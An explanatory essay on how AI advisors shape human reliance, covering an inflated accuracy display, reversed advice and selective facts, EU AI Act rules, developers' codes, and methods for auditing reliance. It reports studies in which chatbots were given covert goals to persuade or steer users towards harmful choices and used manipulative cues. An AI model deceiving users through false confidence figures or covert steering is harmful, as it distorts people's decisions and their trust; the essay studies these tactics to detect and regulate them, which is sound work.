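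If the verdict depends on process instead, an influence is unacceptable when it works through false beliefs, exploited errors or obstructed checks, whatever the results. Under this test the true figure is acceptable, but the inflated figure and the reversed advice are not. The test is less helpful for the pause, which would count as manipulation under some broad accounts. Critics can object that it treats a false number that saves lives the same as one that sells insurance. A defender can answer that process determines whether an influence is manipulation, while whether the manipulation is justified depends on the stakes. That seems right, but whoever approves the display has to answer both questions.

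An influence passes the disclosure rule if it would still work on people who knew exactly what it was and how it worked. The true figure and the pause pass, but the reversed advice fails because a person who knew that the robot was inverting its readings would invert them back. Selected facts would lose much of their effect on technicians who knew that the screen left out contrary readings.

However, the rule fails in both directions. If the advisor asks "Are you sure?" five times, technicians know exactly what it is doing and may give in anyway. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warn that it misses cases such as guilt trips. In the other direction, many companies send staff fake phishing emails as a security exercise. Disclosing each one would make the exercise useless, yet most employees probably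 accept it.

The endorsement rule handles these examples better. It asks whether people would approve of the influence after learning all about it and thinking it over. They would probably reject the nagging and accept the fake phishing emails and the friendly tone. But the question is hypothetical, and developers tend to answer it on behalf of their users. Asking people afterwards also has problems, because a technician may be grateful for a false figure that prevented a mistake, and someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to care more about their career may be grateful for that too. It is better to ask people before the influence has reached them, and to show them the 72, the 42 and the honest alternatives. Technicians choosing between 80% and 90% may answer differently if they can also choose to see the advisor's record in disagreements.

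Advance consent replaces the guess with a real decision. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for taking a promotion has agreed to hear one side, so the selected facts in the answer do not manipulate them. The consent has to come from the person being influenced, so a depot manager cannot give it for the technicians. It also has to be specific, which is a problem for false figures, because technicians who agree to a display that adds ten points know the real figure. If they agree only that some displays may exaggerate, part of the effect survives, but they also have reason to trust the accurate displays less. Someone who knows that half of the displays showing 90% are ten points too high should read every 90% as 85%.

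These rules work better when combined. Disclosure is the right test for influences that work through beliefs, such as a number or a list of facts. Endorsement matters more for influences that work through feelings or effort, such as a tone or a pause, and asking for consent can replace guessing what people would endorse. Outcomes then help to choose among the acceptable influences and to judge how serious a violation is.

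### The verdict on inflated confidence

Suppose a notice beside the screen explains that when the advisor displays 90%, it is right on 80% of pumps. If technicians then treat the displayed 90% as they treated an accurate 80%, their reliance returns to 50% and they get 750 pumps right, so the 30 extra correct diagnoses depended on their not knowing that the display was exaggerated.

A vaguer notice could do more damage, because technicians would not know how much to subtract. If it cut their reliance to 40%, they would get 740 right. In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, warnings about an overconfident AI also made people reject more right advice. Even without a notice, technicians may slowly discover the fault through their repairs. Once they work out that the number is false, they have reason to doubt everything else on the screen.

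Defenders of the inflated figure may reply that the rescaling can be disclosed. Weather forecasts often give a "feels like" temperature that differs from the thermometer reading, and people don't feel deceived because the label explains the number. On the probability curve that Nizri and colleagues used, a display has to show about 91% to feel like 80%. The depot could show a "strength of advice" score on that scale, publish the conversion and ask the technicians to agree to it.

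This reply is right that rescaling is not deceptive in itself, since everyone can know the agreed scale. Whether it would still help depends on why the honest 80% had too little effect. The technicians may have misread the figure in a way that knowing the conversion wouldn't correct, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after we have measured both. In that case a score of 91 would still feel about right to them, and it would still help. But perhaps they understood 80% and trusted their own judgement more than they should have. Then the inflated figure worked by making them believe the machine was better than it was, and publishing the conversion would cancel the effect.

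The depot can find out which explanation is right by giving the conversion to half of the technicians. If they still follow the advisor in about 80% of disagreements, the display was correcting a misreading. If they drop back towards 50%, its effect depended on a false belief. The effect of the warnings in the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues is only weak evidence for the false belief, because their AI was right just 70% of the time and its exaggeration was not designed to correct anything.

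An open scale has other problems. People differ in how they read probabilities, so a score that corrects one technician's misreading will mislead a colleague who reads percentages accurately. A technician who wants to compare the score with the advisor's log has to convert it first. If the developers choose the scale, they are setting it for people whose reliance they may profit from.

The 90% figure the developers shipped is manipulation. It worked by giving technicians a false belief about the advisor, the developers had no evidence that technicians misread the true figure, and telling technicians the figure was inflated would probably have undone the effect. Because results improved, the wrong is less serious than showing the same figure for a worse advisor. Restoring the 80% figure alone would lose 30 correct diagnoses per thousand. The depot should instead tell the technicians what happened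 and replace the figure with the advisor's record when it disagreed with them, which is 240 right out of 380. If that does not raise reliance enough, the open scale is worth trying.

Someone who cares mostly about outcomes could accept all of this and still want to keep a false figure in an emergency, when nobody has time to explain a scale. They would be arguing that the manipulation is justified, and they should have to show that no honest display would work.

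### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these rules into law. The ban on manipulation in its Article 5 applies only when four conditions hold together, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
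3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second and third conditions concern the process and the fourth concerns the outcome, so Article 5 prohibits influence only when both are bad. The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. This would include an advisor that learned to display 90% because technicians then accepted more of its advice.

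The inflated figure probably meets the first three conditions. It is false information meant to influence technicians, and it changes what they decide in about a third of their disagreements with the advisor. But it fails the fourth, because half a day's wasted work on 42 pumps is neither severe nor lasting. In one of the European Commission's own examples, even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort.

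The answer is less clear when mistakes injure people. Suppose a hospital's advisor produced the same numbers with doctors and patients, so that a false figure spared 72 patients a mistake but caused 42 others to lose a correct diagnosis. In the smoking example, the person who suffers the discomfort also gets the benefit, but here the harm and the benefit fall on different people, and Article 5 refers to significant harm to "another person". The European Commission lists factors for judging whether harm is significant, such as its severity, scale and reversibility and the vulnerability of the victims, but the list does not include benefits to other people. A regulator could therefore prohibit the display despite the better overall results, or could decide that a tool that reduces mistakes is not harmful. The same uncertainty applies to a robot that gave firefighters false advice that they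 were meant to reverse, though that would be harder to defend because anyone who believed the robot could walk into danger without protection.

The forced pause and the true figure are lawful, since neither uses a prohibited technique. Presenting facts selectively can count as a prohibited technique. The European Commission cites a consumer law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so a shopping chatbot that hid a product's drawbacks could break it without violating Article 5. That law protects consumers, so it would not help the depot's technicians.

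A warm tone is lawful in most cases. In the European Commission's examples, the ban does not cover a companion chatbot whose human-like manner makes it more engaging, provided that it does not foster unhealthy dependence. A companion that makes people emotionally dependent and leads to suicidal behaviour counts as causing significant harm. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that this distinction will protect people, because a chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant.

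Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). This does not satisfy the disclosure rule for a warm tone, because it doesn't tell people that somebody chose the chatbot's manner to increase their reliance. Krook also points to evidence that such labels can deepen people's trust in the system.

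The definitions are open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on a 2023 draft, proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. A technician who sees the 90% figure lacks accurate information. One who responds to a warm tone may lack only an understanding of how it affects them, so this definition would bring more cases within the third condition. They also wanted the ban to cover changes in people's preferences. Otherwise a chatbot could persuade someone to care more about their career now and affect their decisions only years later, when the link would be hard to prove.

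The 2026 changes to the rules do not affect these cases. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, nothing already in force was rolled back, so the ban on manipulation still stands. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that most member states had seen no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had little experience of applying it. The enforcement rules took effect only on 2 August 2026. Companies that break the manipulation ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

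### Over-reliance in high-risk systems

Article 14 of the Act deals with reliance more directly, but only for systems that the law classifies as high-risk, such as an advisor that helps officials decide who gets welfare benefits. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that the people who oversee such a system can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 15 requires the system's instructions to state its accuracy.

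An inflated figure is hard to reconcile with these duties. The instructions for a benefits advisor would have to declare 80% while the screen showed 90%, and an official who believed the screen would misunderstand the system's limits. Anyone who did not know that the advice had been reversed could not interpret it correctly. A forced pause fits the rules well, although the Act does not require one. It is less certain whether a warm tone or selected facts would comply, and the answer probably depends on whether officials could still see the advisor's weaknesses.

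Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. A display that left officials overriding good advice half the time could satisfy the article, even if more applicants got the wrong decision as a result.

The amendments also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The duties would probably not apply to the pump advisor, because the amended Act no longer counts AI as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

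### Developers' own rules

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code is concerned with models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. None of the six cases would qualify if it occurred at a single depot. A warm tone or a habit of selecting facts could qualify in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it is not yet obvious how to recognise such a case. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories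 has discussed how companies should identify manipulation scenarios.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar scope. Since September 2025 it has covered models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary.

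Rules for how a model should behave in conversation come closer to the six cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and to avoid creating false impressions, even through true statements or selective framing. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the disclosure rule. Its approach to dependence resembles the endorsement rule. People may rely on Claude for work they cannot do themselves, and it matters whether they would approve of this on reflection. It does not count arguing one side at a user's request as dishonest. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, similarly bars the company's models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by selectively emphasising or omitting facts.

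| Case | Article 5 | High-risk rules (from December 2027) | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy figure | Permits | Permit, and require a declared accuracy | Permits |
| Inflated figure | Permits at the depot, open where errors injure people | Probably forbid | Forbids |
| Forced pause | Permits | Permit | Does not address |
| Warm tone | Permits, unless it fosters harmful dependence | Leave open | Permits, unless the aim is to increase reliance |
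| Advice given to be reversed | Open where errors injure people | Probably forbid | Forbids |
| True but selected facts | Permits at the depot, open where serious harm is likely | Leave open | Forbids if they leave a false impression |

The constitution is the strictest of the three on inflated confidence, but it has less force than a law. Anthropic uses it in training, and concedes in *Claude's new constitution* that the model's outputs may not always live up to it. It also governs only what the model does, so if the pump advisor ran on Claude and the developers' software added ten points to the figure before displaying it, Claude would not have violated the constitution. The depot's best protection may be its purchase contract, which could require every figure on the screen to match the advisor's measured record and give the depot the right to check.

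## Measuring influence on reliance in a deployed advisor

A right to check is useful only if the depot knows what to measure. The software's count of accepted recommendations is not enough, but a randomised test can show whether something on the screen helps technicians tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the vendor offers an update that makes the advisor's messages friendlier, and the depot wants to know how the new wording affects technicians before giving it to all of them.

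### The test, step by step

1. Choose one cue and hold everything else fixed. If the update also changes the recommendations, nobody will be able to say whether technicians responded to the tone or to better advice.
2. Ask the technician for a diagnosis before the advice appears, so that the log shows every disagreement.
3. Have the software pick the old or the new wording at random for each pump. Comparing this month with last month would confuse the effect of the wording with that of new staff or a harder run of pumps.
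4. Establish the real fault afterwards. Whoever records it should not know which wording the technician saw.
5. For each wording, work out how often technicians followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Compare the change in the reliance level with the change in discrimination.
6. Repeat the comparison where the advisor's accuracy differs, for example on small and large pumps or on two versions of the software. This applies the warranted-trust test to real work.
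7. Log whether technicians check the advice, with a meter or against the advisor's record.
8. Run the test again after several weeks, then withdraw the cue and keep measuring.

Technicians should know that the wording will vary and why, but not which version they will see next. A deliberately false display is harder to test fairly because the test would deceive half of the participants. The depot can compare honest displays instead.

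If an experiment randomises by pump, a technician who reads friendly messages on half of the pumps may also warm to the advisor on the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Randomising by technician avoids this but needs many more technicians.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) have already varied how often people see a cue, in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*. They had 151 people decide, for each of 60 images of distorted text, whether to read it themselves or leave it to an AI that was right half the time. The AI's confidence appeared on anything from none to all of the images, depending on the person. The researchers trained a model on these records to predict what a person would do with and without the confidence figure, and its predictions were right about 82% of the time. In a second experiment, the model's predictions determined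 when 52 new people saw the figure. Their choices stayed about as good when they saw it less often, but the choices of people who saw it at random got worse.

The random group came from the earlier experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The model is also designed to make the chance that a person relies on the AI equal to the AI's chance of being right, which isn't always the best target. Someone with a 50% chance of reading an image correctly should always rely on an AI with an 80% chance, not just 80% of the time.

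Establishing the right answer can introduce bias, because in many fields the decision determines whether anyone learns that answer. A hospital that takes biopsies only when the doctor suspects cancer learns little about the patients the doctor sent home. It would also have to follow up a random sample of those patients, or its follow rates would describe only decisions to take a biopsy.

### What each result points to

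| Result with the cue switched on | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Discrimination rises, whatever happens to the reliance level | Calibration, if the gain holds when the advisor's accuracy changes |
| Reliance rises but discrimination does not | The cue pushes people towards right and wrong advice alike; results may still improve, so find out how it works |
| Reliance rises and discrimination falls | The cue makes wrong advice harder to recognise |
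| Reliance rises as much where the advisor is poor as where it is good | The extra reliance does not depend on the advisor's quality |
| People skip checks that would have been worth making | The cue obstructs checking |
| The effect fades over several weeks | People have learned the advisor's real record, or no longer notice the cue |
| Reliance stays high after the cue is gone | People have formed a habit, or have lost some of their own skill |
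| Nothing changes | The cue has no effect, or the test was too small to detect one |

Some of these results need further measurement. To tell habit from lost skill, the depot can have technicians diagnose a few randomly chosen pumps without the advisor and see whether they still get 70% right. To judge whether technicians were right to skip checks, it can test a random sample of the pumps they did not test. If the advice was wrong on more than a quarter of those pumps, the hour-long test would have been worth doing.

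An experiment with 240 people shows why the audit needs both follow rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some of them also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. With this display, people followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6%, up from 56.2%). Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, therefore barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. The display changed decisions only when the two partial conclusions agreed. People treated that agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether it was.

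An auditor who measured only over-reliance would have rejected this display because people accepted more wrong advice, while one who measured only under-reliance would have approved it. Partial measurement is also common in research. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Five measured people's accuracy in cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, which does not separate judging the advice better from relying on it more.

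### How many cases the test needs

Discrimination is much harder to measure than reliance, because a good advisor gives little wrong advice from which to estimate one of the two follow rates. For a test with two equal groups of cases, one with the cue and one without,

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × [f_R(1 − f_R)/(1 − w) + f_W(1 − f_W)/w] / d²

Here n is the number of disagreements each group needs, f_R and f_W are the follow rates for right and wrong advice, w is the share of disagreements in which the advice is wrong, and d is the smallest change in discrimination worth detecting. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the squared term is about 7.85. The formula uses the same follow rates for both groups, which is close enough for planning.

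Suppose people follow about 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, the advice is wrong in a tenth of disagreements, and the auditor wants to detect a 10-point change in the gap. The bracket is then 0.21/0.9 + 0.24/0.1 = 2.63, and n is about 4,130 disagreements per group, including about 413 cases of wrong advice. The auditor must know the right answer in all of the roughly 8,260 disagreements across both groups. Wrong advice contributes 2.4 of the 2.63, so collecting more cases of right advice would barely help.

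| What the test has to detect, with the same follow rates | Disagreements per group |
|---|---|
| 10-point change in discrimination, advice wrong in 10% of disagreements | 4,130 |
| 10-point change in discrimination, advice wrong in 37%, as at the depot | 1,540 |
| 10-point change in discrimination, advice wrong in 50% | 1,410 |
| 10-point change in the reliance level, advice wrong in 10% | 350 |

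Detecting a change in the reliance level takes about a twelfth as many cases, which may be one reason vendors prefer to report that level. To collect two groups of 1,540 disagreements, the depot would need about 8,100 pumps, which would take more than two years at 300 repairs a month. Several depots could pool their results, or the depot could settle for detecting only larger changes, since detecting a 20-point change takes a quarter as many cases.

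The developers' original test used a thousand pumps for each version, which was too few to measure discrimination well. It produced 380 disagreements for each version, enough to establish that reliance had risen from 50% to 80%. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in discrimination would have extended about 13 points either side of the estimate, so the inflated figure could have made technicians noticeably better or worse at spotting wrong advice without the developers detecting it.

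The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely quite true. One technician's decisions resemble each other because some people defer and others do not. If the depot randomises by technician, the usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of disagreements per technician and ρ is the correlation between one technician's decisions. With 40 disagreements each and a correlation of only 0.05, n rises from 4,130 to about 12,200. Randomising by pump avoids most of this problem because each technician contributes to both groups. The advisor's mistakes can also be related. If it misreads one make of pump 50 times, the auditor learns little more from those 50 cases than from a handful.

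### Measuring how far people move

Even when advice has no right answer, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to support a policy, an auditor can record people's views before and after the conversation and compare them with the views of people who saw the arguments in another form. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first marked their position, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a public policy, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements to take. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them to one side. In one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they didn't ask for such cues and told it not to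 invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants then marked their position again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

In the public policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers steered it to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. If the cues had caused most of the persuasion, people who talked to the steered model should have changed their minds far more often. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched.

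| Topic | Read cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, the model changed many more minds than the cards did, but the small differences between the two model groups were not statistically significant. On health, only the model that used manipulative cues did better than the cards. Individual cues were not consistently linked to larger or smaller changes in people's views. People changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

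Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to estimate influence, though it does show how often a system attempts manipulation, which also matters. The count depends on which cues are included. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight, among them false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. None of the eight covers a false confidence figure, so an auditor who counted only these would have found nothing wrong with the depot's display.

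Another limit for an audit is that every version of the experiment, including the cards, favoured one side. The model may have persuaded people partly by answering their questions, which cards cannot do. An auditor would want another group to talk with the same model when it is instructed to help them decide. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its advisor on British investors should not assume that the result holds for Indian patients.

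### Signs in ordinary logs

Most companies will not run an experiment on every topic, but they all have conversation logs they can study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In one pattern of handing over decisions, people asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

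Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common, potential distortion of a person's view of reality, occurred in 0.076%, which would be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

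Figures like these help an auditor decide where to run a randomised test first. For a general chatbot, that would be relationship advice before programming advice. The figures cannot replace the test, because the logs contain no matching conversations without the cue and seldom record what people did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they regard as a lower bound. They also found that, among conversations users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common during 2025, but they could not tell whether this was because of new models, a different mix of users, or people confiding more.

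The way people use an advisor's answers may also show whether they over-rely on it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 participants as they worked with a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them. They measured over-reliance mainly by how many of these errors reached the final work. They then grouped similar short stretches of activity and kept the groups that also predicted over-reliance in held-out data.

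| Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Trip planning and article summary | No matching pattern | Read the task carefully before using the chatbot |
| Survival ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer once, then ranked the items themselves |
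| Article summary | Scrolled roughly to a place and pasted long passages | Went to specific places and made small edits |
| Survival ranking | Hesitated, asked the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

The last pattern suggests that not every pause is a sign of careful thought. These signs come from particular tasks, and some come from very few people. The hesitation pattern appeared in a group of nine. The study also measured only how people handled errors. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will do badly when the chatbot is wrong but may do well, and quickly, when it is right. The depot could use similar signs, such as accepting a recommendation within two seconds, to choose which cases to examine, but it would still have to randomise a cue to find out whether the cue causes them.

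### Showing people the tactics

An auditor can also apply the disclosure rule directly by revealing an influence as it happens. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. It labels replies that use emotional, cognitive or social pressure, highlights the relevant phrase on request, explains how the phrase may work and names the hidden incentive behind it.

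In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The chatbot was secretly steering all of them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions about their savings. Participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those who used the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's direction. Those who also saw the labels, which appeared after its third reply, moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

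That is a large effect for a few labels, but every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Without a group that used an honest chatbot through the same interface, we can't tell whether the labels helped people recognise bad advice or made them suspicious of any advice. People with labels rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased, but their stated intention to follow the advice fell less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics. No resistance appeared in 40.5% of their messages, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives.

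An audit can easily add the missing group. The depot would show some technicians an accurate note about the wording, such as "The vendor made these messages friendlier to increase acceptance", and compare follow rates for right and wrong advice. If the note removes most of the extra reliance on both, the effect depended on technicians not knowing about it. If it removes the extra reliance only on wrong advice, the note helps them tell right advice from wrong, and the depot should probably keep it.

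Smith and colleagues could label tactics reliably because they instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before each reply, and the interface read that choice. A company that writes its own advisor's instructions could do something similar, but a friendly tone that the advisor picked up in training would not appear in those choices. The experiment lasted only one session, so it does not show whether people would still read the labels after a month.

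### Missing answers and missing first opinions

An auditor often doesn't know the right answers. The cheapest solution is to verify a random sample, using an expert panel or a slower and more reliable method, and to count only the verified cases when calculating the sample size. Some answers become known later without checking, as when a loan defaults or a tumour returns, and the auditor can store the advice and the decision until then.

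Most deployed advisors also don't ask for people's first opinion. Asking every time takes effort and changes behaviour, so the depot could ask on one pump in ten, chosen at random, and check whether technicians behave differently on the rest. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead estimates how often people accept advice by comparing their decisions with those of a control group who judged the same cases without AI.

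Suppose the advisor's diagnosis for a pump is "electrical", and 40% of technicians who see only the readings say "mechanical", compared with 16% of those who also see the advice. The advice removed 24 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 24/40, or 60%. The auditor averages these rates separately for right and wrong advice to get the two follow rates.

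The estimate describes groups, so it misses people who changed their answers in opposite directions. The study also set the rate to zero when people moved away from the advice or when the result came out above 100%, which can distort the average if there are few people per case. The method also needs several people to judge the same case, but a pump gets only one repair, so the depot would have to use saved readings from past repairs.

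### Errors that nobody should plant

Measuring discrimination requires cases where the advice is wrong, and the quickest way to get them is to plant errors. Researchers can do this safely in a laboratory and explain it to participants afterwards. In a hospital, a planted error could injure a patient, and even at the depot each one may waste half a day.

Past cases are a better source. The depot can replay repairs whose faults it knows, show the advisor's original recommendations, and include more of those that were wrong. If half of the advice is wrong, each group needs about 1,410 disagreements instead of 4,130. However, technicians have nothing at stake in a replay, and if they learn the answers as they go, they will soon notice that the advice is unusually bad and trust it less. It is better to withhold the answers until the end and to use the replay to compare the two cues, not to estimate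 how often technicians follow advice on a normal day.

Software updates offer another opportunity, since one version often makes mistakes that another does not. If the depot installs an update on a random half of its pumps, it can compare reliance on the two versions without deliberately making anyone's advice worse.

Simulated users let researchers test interactions that would be too risky for real people, but the results may not generalize. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when told to and in 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, more than twice the rates with real people. Such simulations can help find problems but give poor estimates of how common they are.

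### Automated judges that mislabel

Nobody can read a million conversations, so auditors ask a language model to label them. If the model's error rates are known, a standard correction removes the average effect of its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate these rates from a smaller set of cases that both humans and the model have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Then

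true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Akbulut and colleagues' judge classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly. Its published scores on these examples imply a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 95%. If its error rates were the same on whole replies in real conversations, correcting for them would lower the 30.3% to about 29% and the 8.8% to about 5%. This correction matters most when an auditor is measuring something rare, as Sharma and colleagues were. If their classifier wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, about two thirds of the cases it found would be false alarms. They report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure is too coarse to rule that out.

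The correction works only if the labelled cases resemble the real ones. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrected estimates become unstable when the labelled set is small, and a mismatch between that set and the real responses can cause a bias that the paper's own diagnostic checks would miss. Using one labelled set to compare two models is also risky, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. If it misses more manipulation in friendly replies than in curt ones, the friendlier model will look less manipulative than it is. An auditor should therefore label fresh samples from each model.

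Manipulation raises a more basic difficulty, because people disagree about which replies count as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues' judge matched human labels on only 57.3% of a set of hard examples. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with other human raters, but both levels of agreement were close to chance. When Smith and colleagues had two people independently label 100 replies, the two agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with either.

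It helps to ask the judge narrower questions whose answers anyone can check, such as "Does the reply state a success rate that differs from the log?" or "Does the reply mention any reading that contradicts the recommendation?", because "Is this reply manipulative?" invites disagreement. A reviewer can then decide what a pattern of answers to the narrower questions means.

### Ratings, and who does the measuring

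User ratings are a convenient measure because every company has them, but they can be higher for conversations that may harm users. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when people showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values. They stayed above average when people showed signs of having adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

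A rating is least useful when the person has not found out about the mistake. The depot can still ask technicians whether the messages are clear or irritating, but it should ask whether the advice was good only after they have opened the pump. A chatbot company could ask a random sample of users a month later what they did and whether they would do it again. People who stopped using the chatbot are less likely to reply, and they may have the most regrets.

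Operators who test their own systems have reasons to choose a flattering measure, stop the test at a convenient moment or leave a result unpublished. Google DeepMind tested Google's own model, and two of the Claude study's four authors work at Anthropic. Both teams published unwelcome results and released many of their materials, including Sharma and colleagues' classification prompts. Others can use these to examine a different chatbot, but they cannot rerun the analysis on users' private conversations with Claude.

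The depot is better placed because it can do the measuring itself. Before the test begins, it should write down which cue it is testing, how many disagreements it will collect and what result would make it refuse the update. It should keep the record of real faults and the list of which pumps got which wording, and share them with the vendor only after the test is over. The depot has interests too, mainly in fewer wasted half-days, and might accept a cue that raises output while its technicians forget how to diagnose a pump. The technicians should therefore also see the results, including how often they are right without the advisor.
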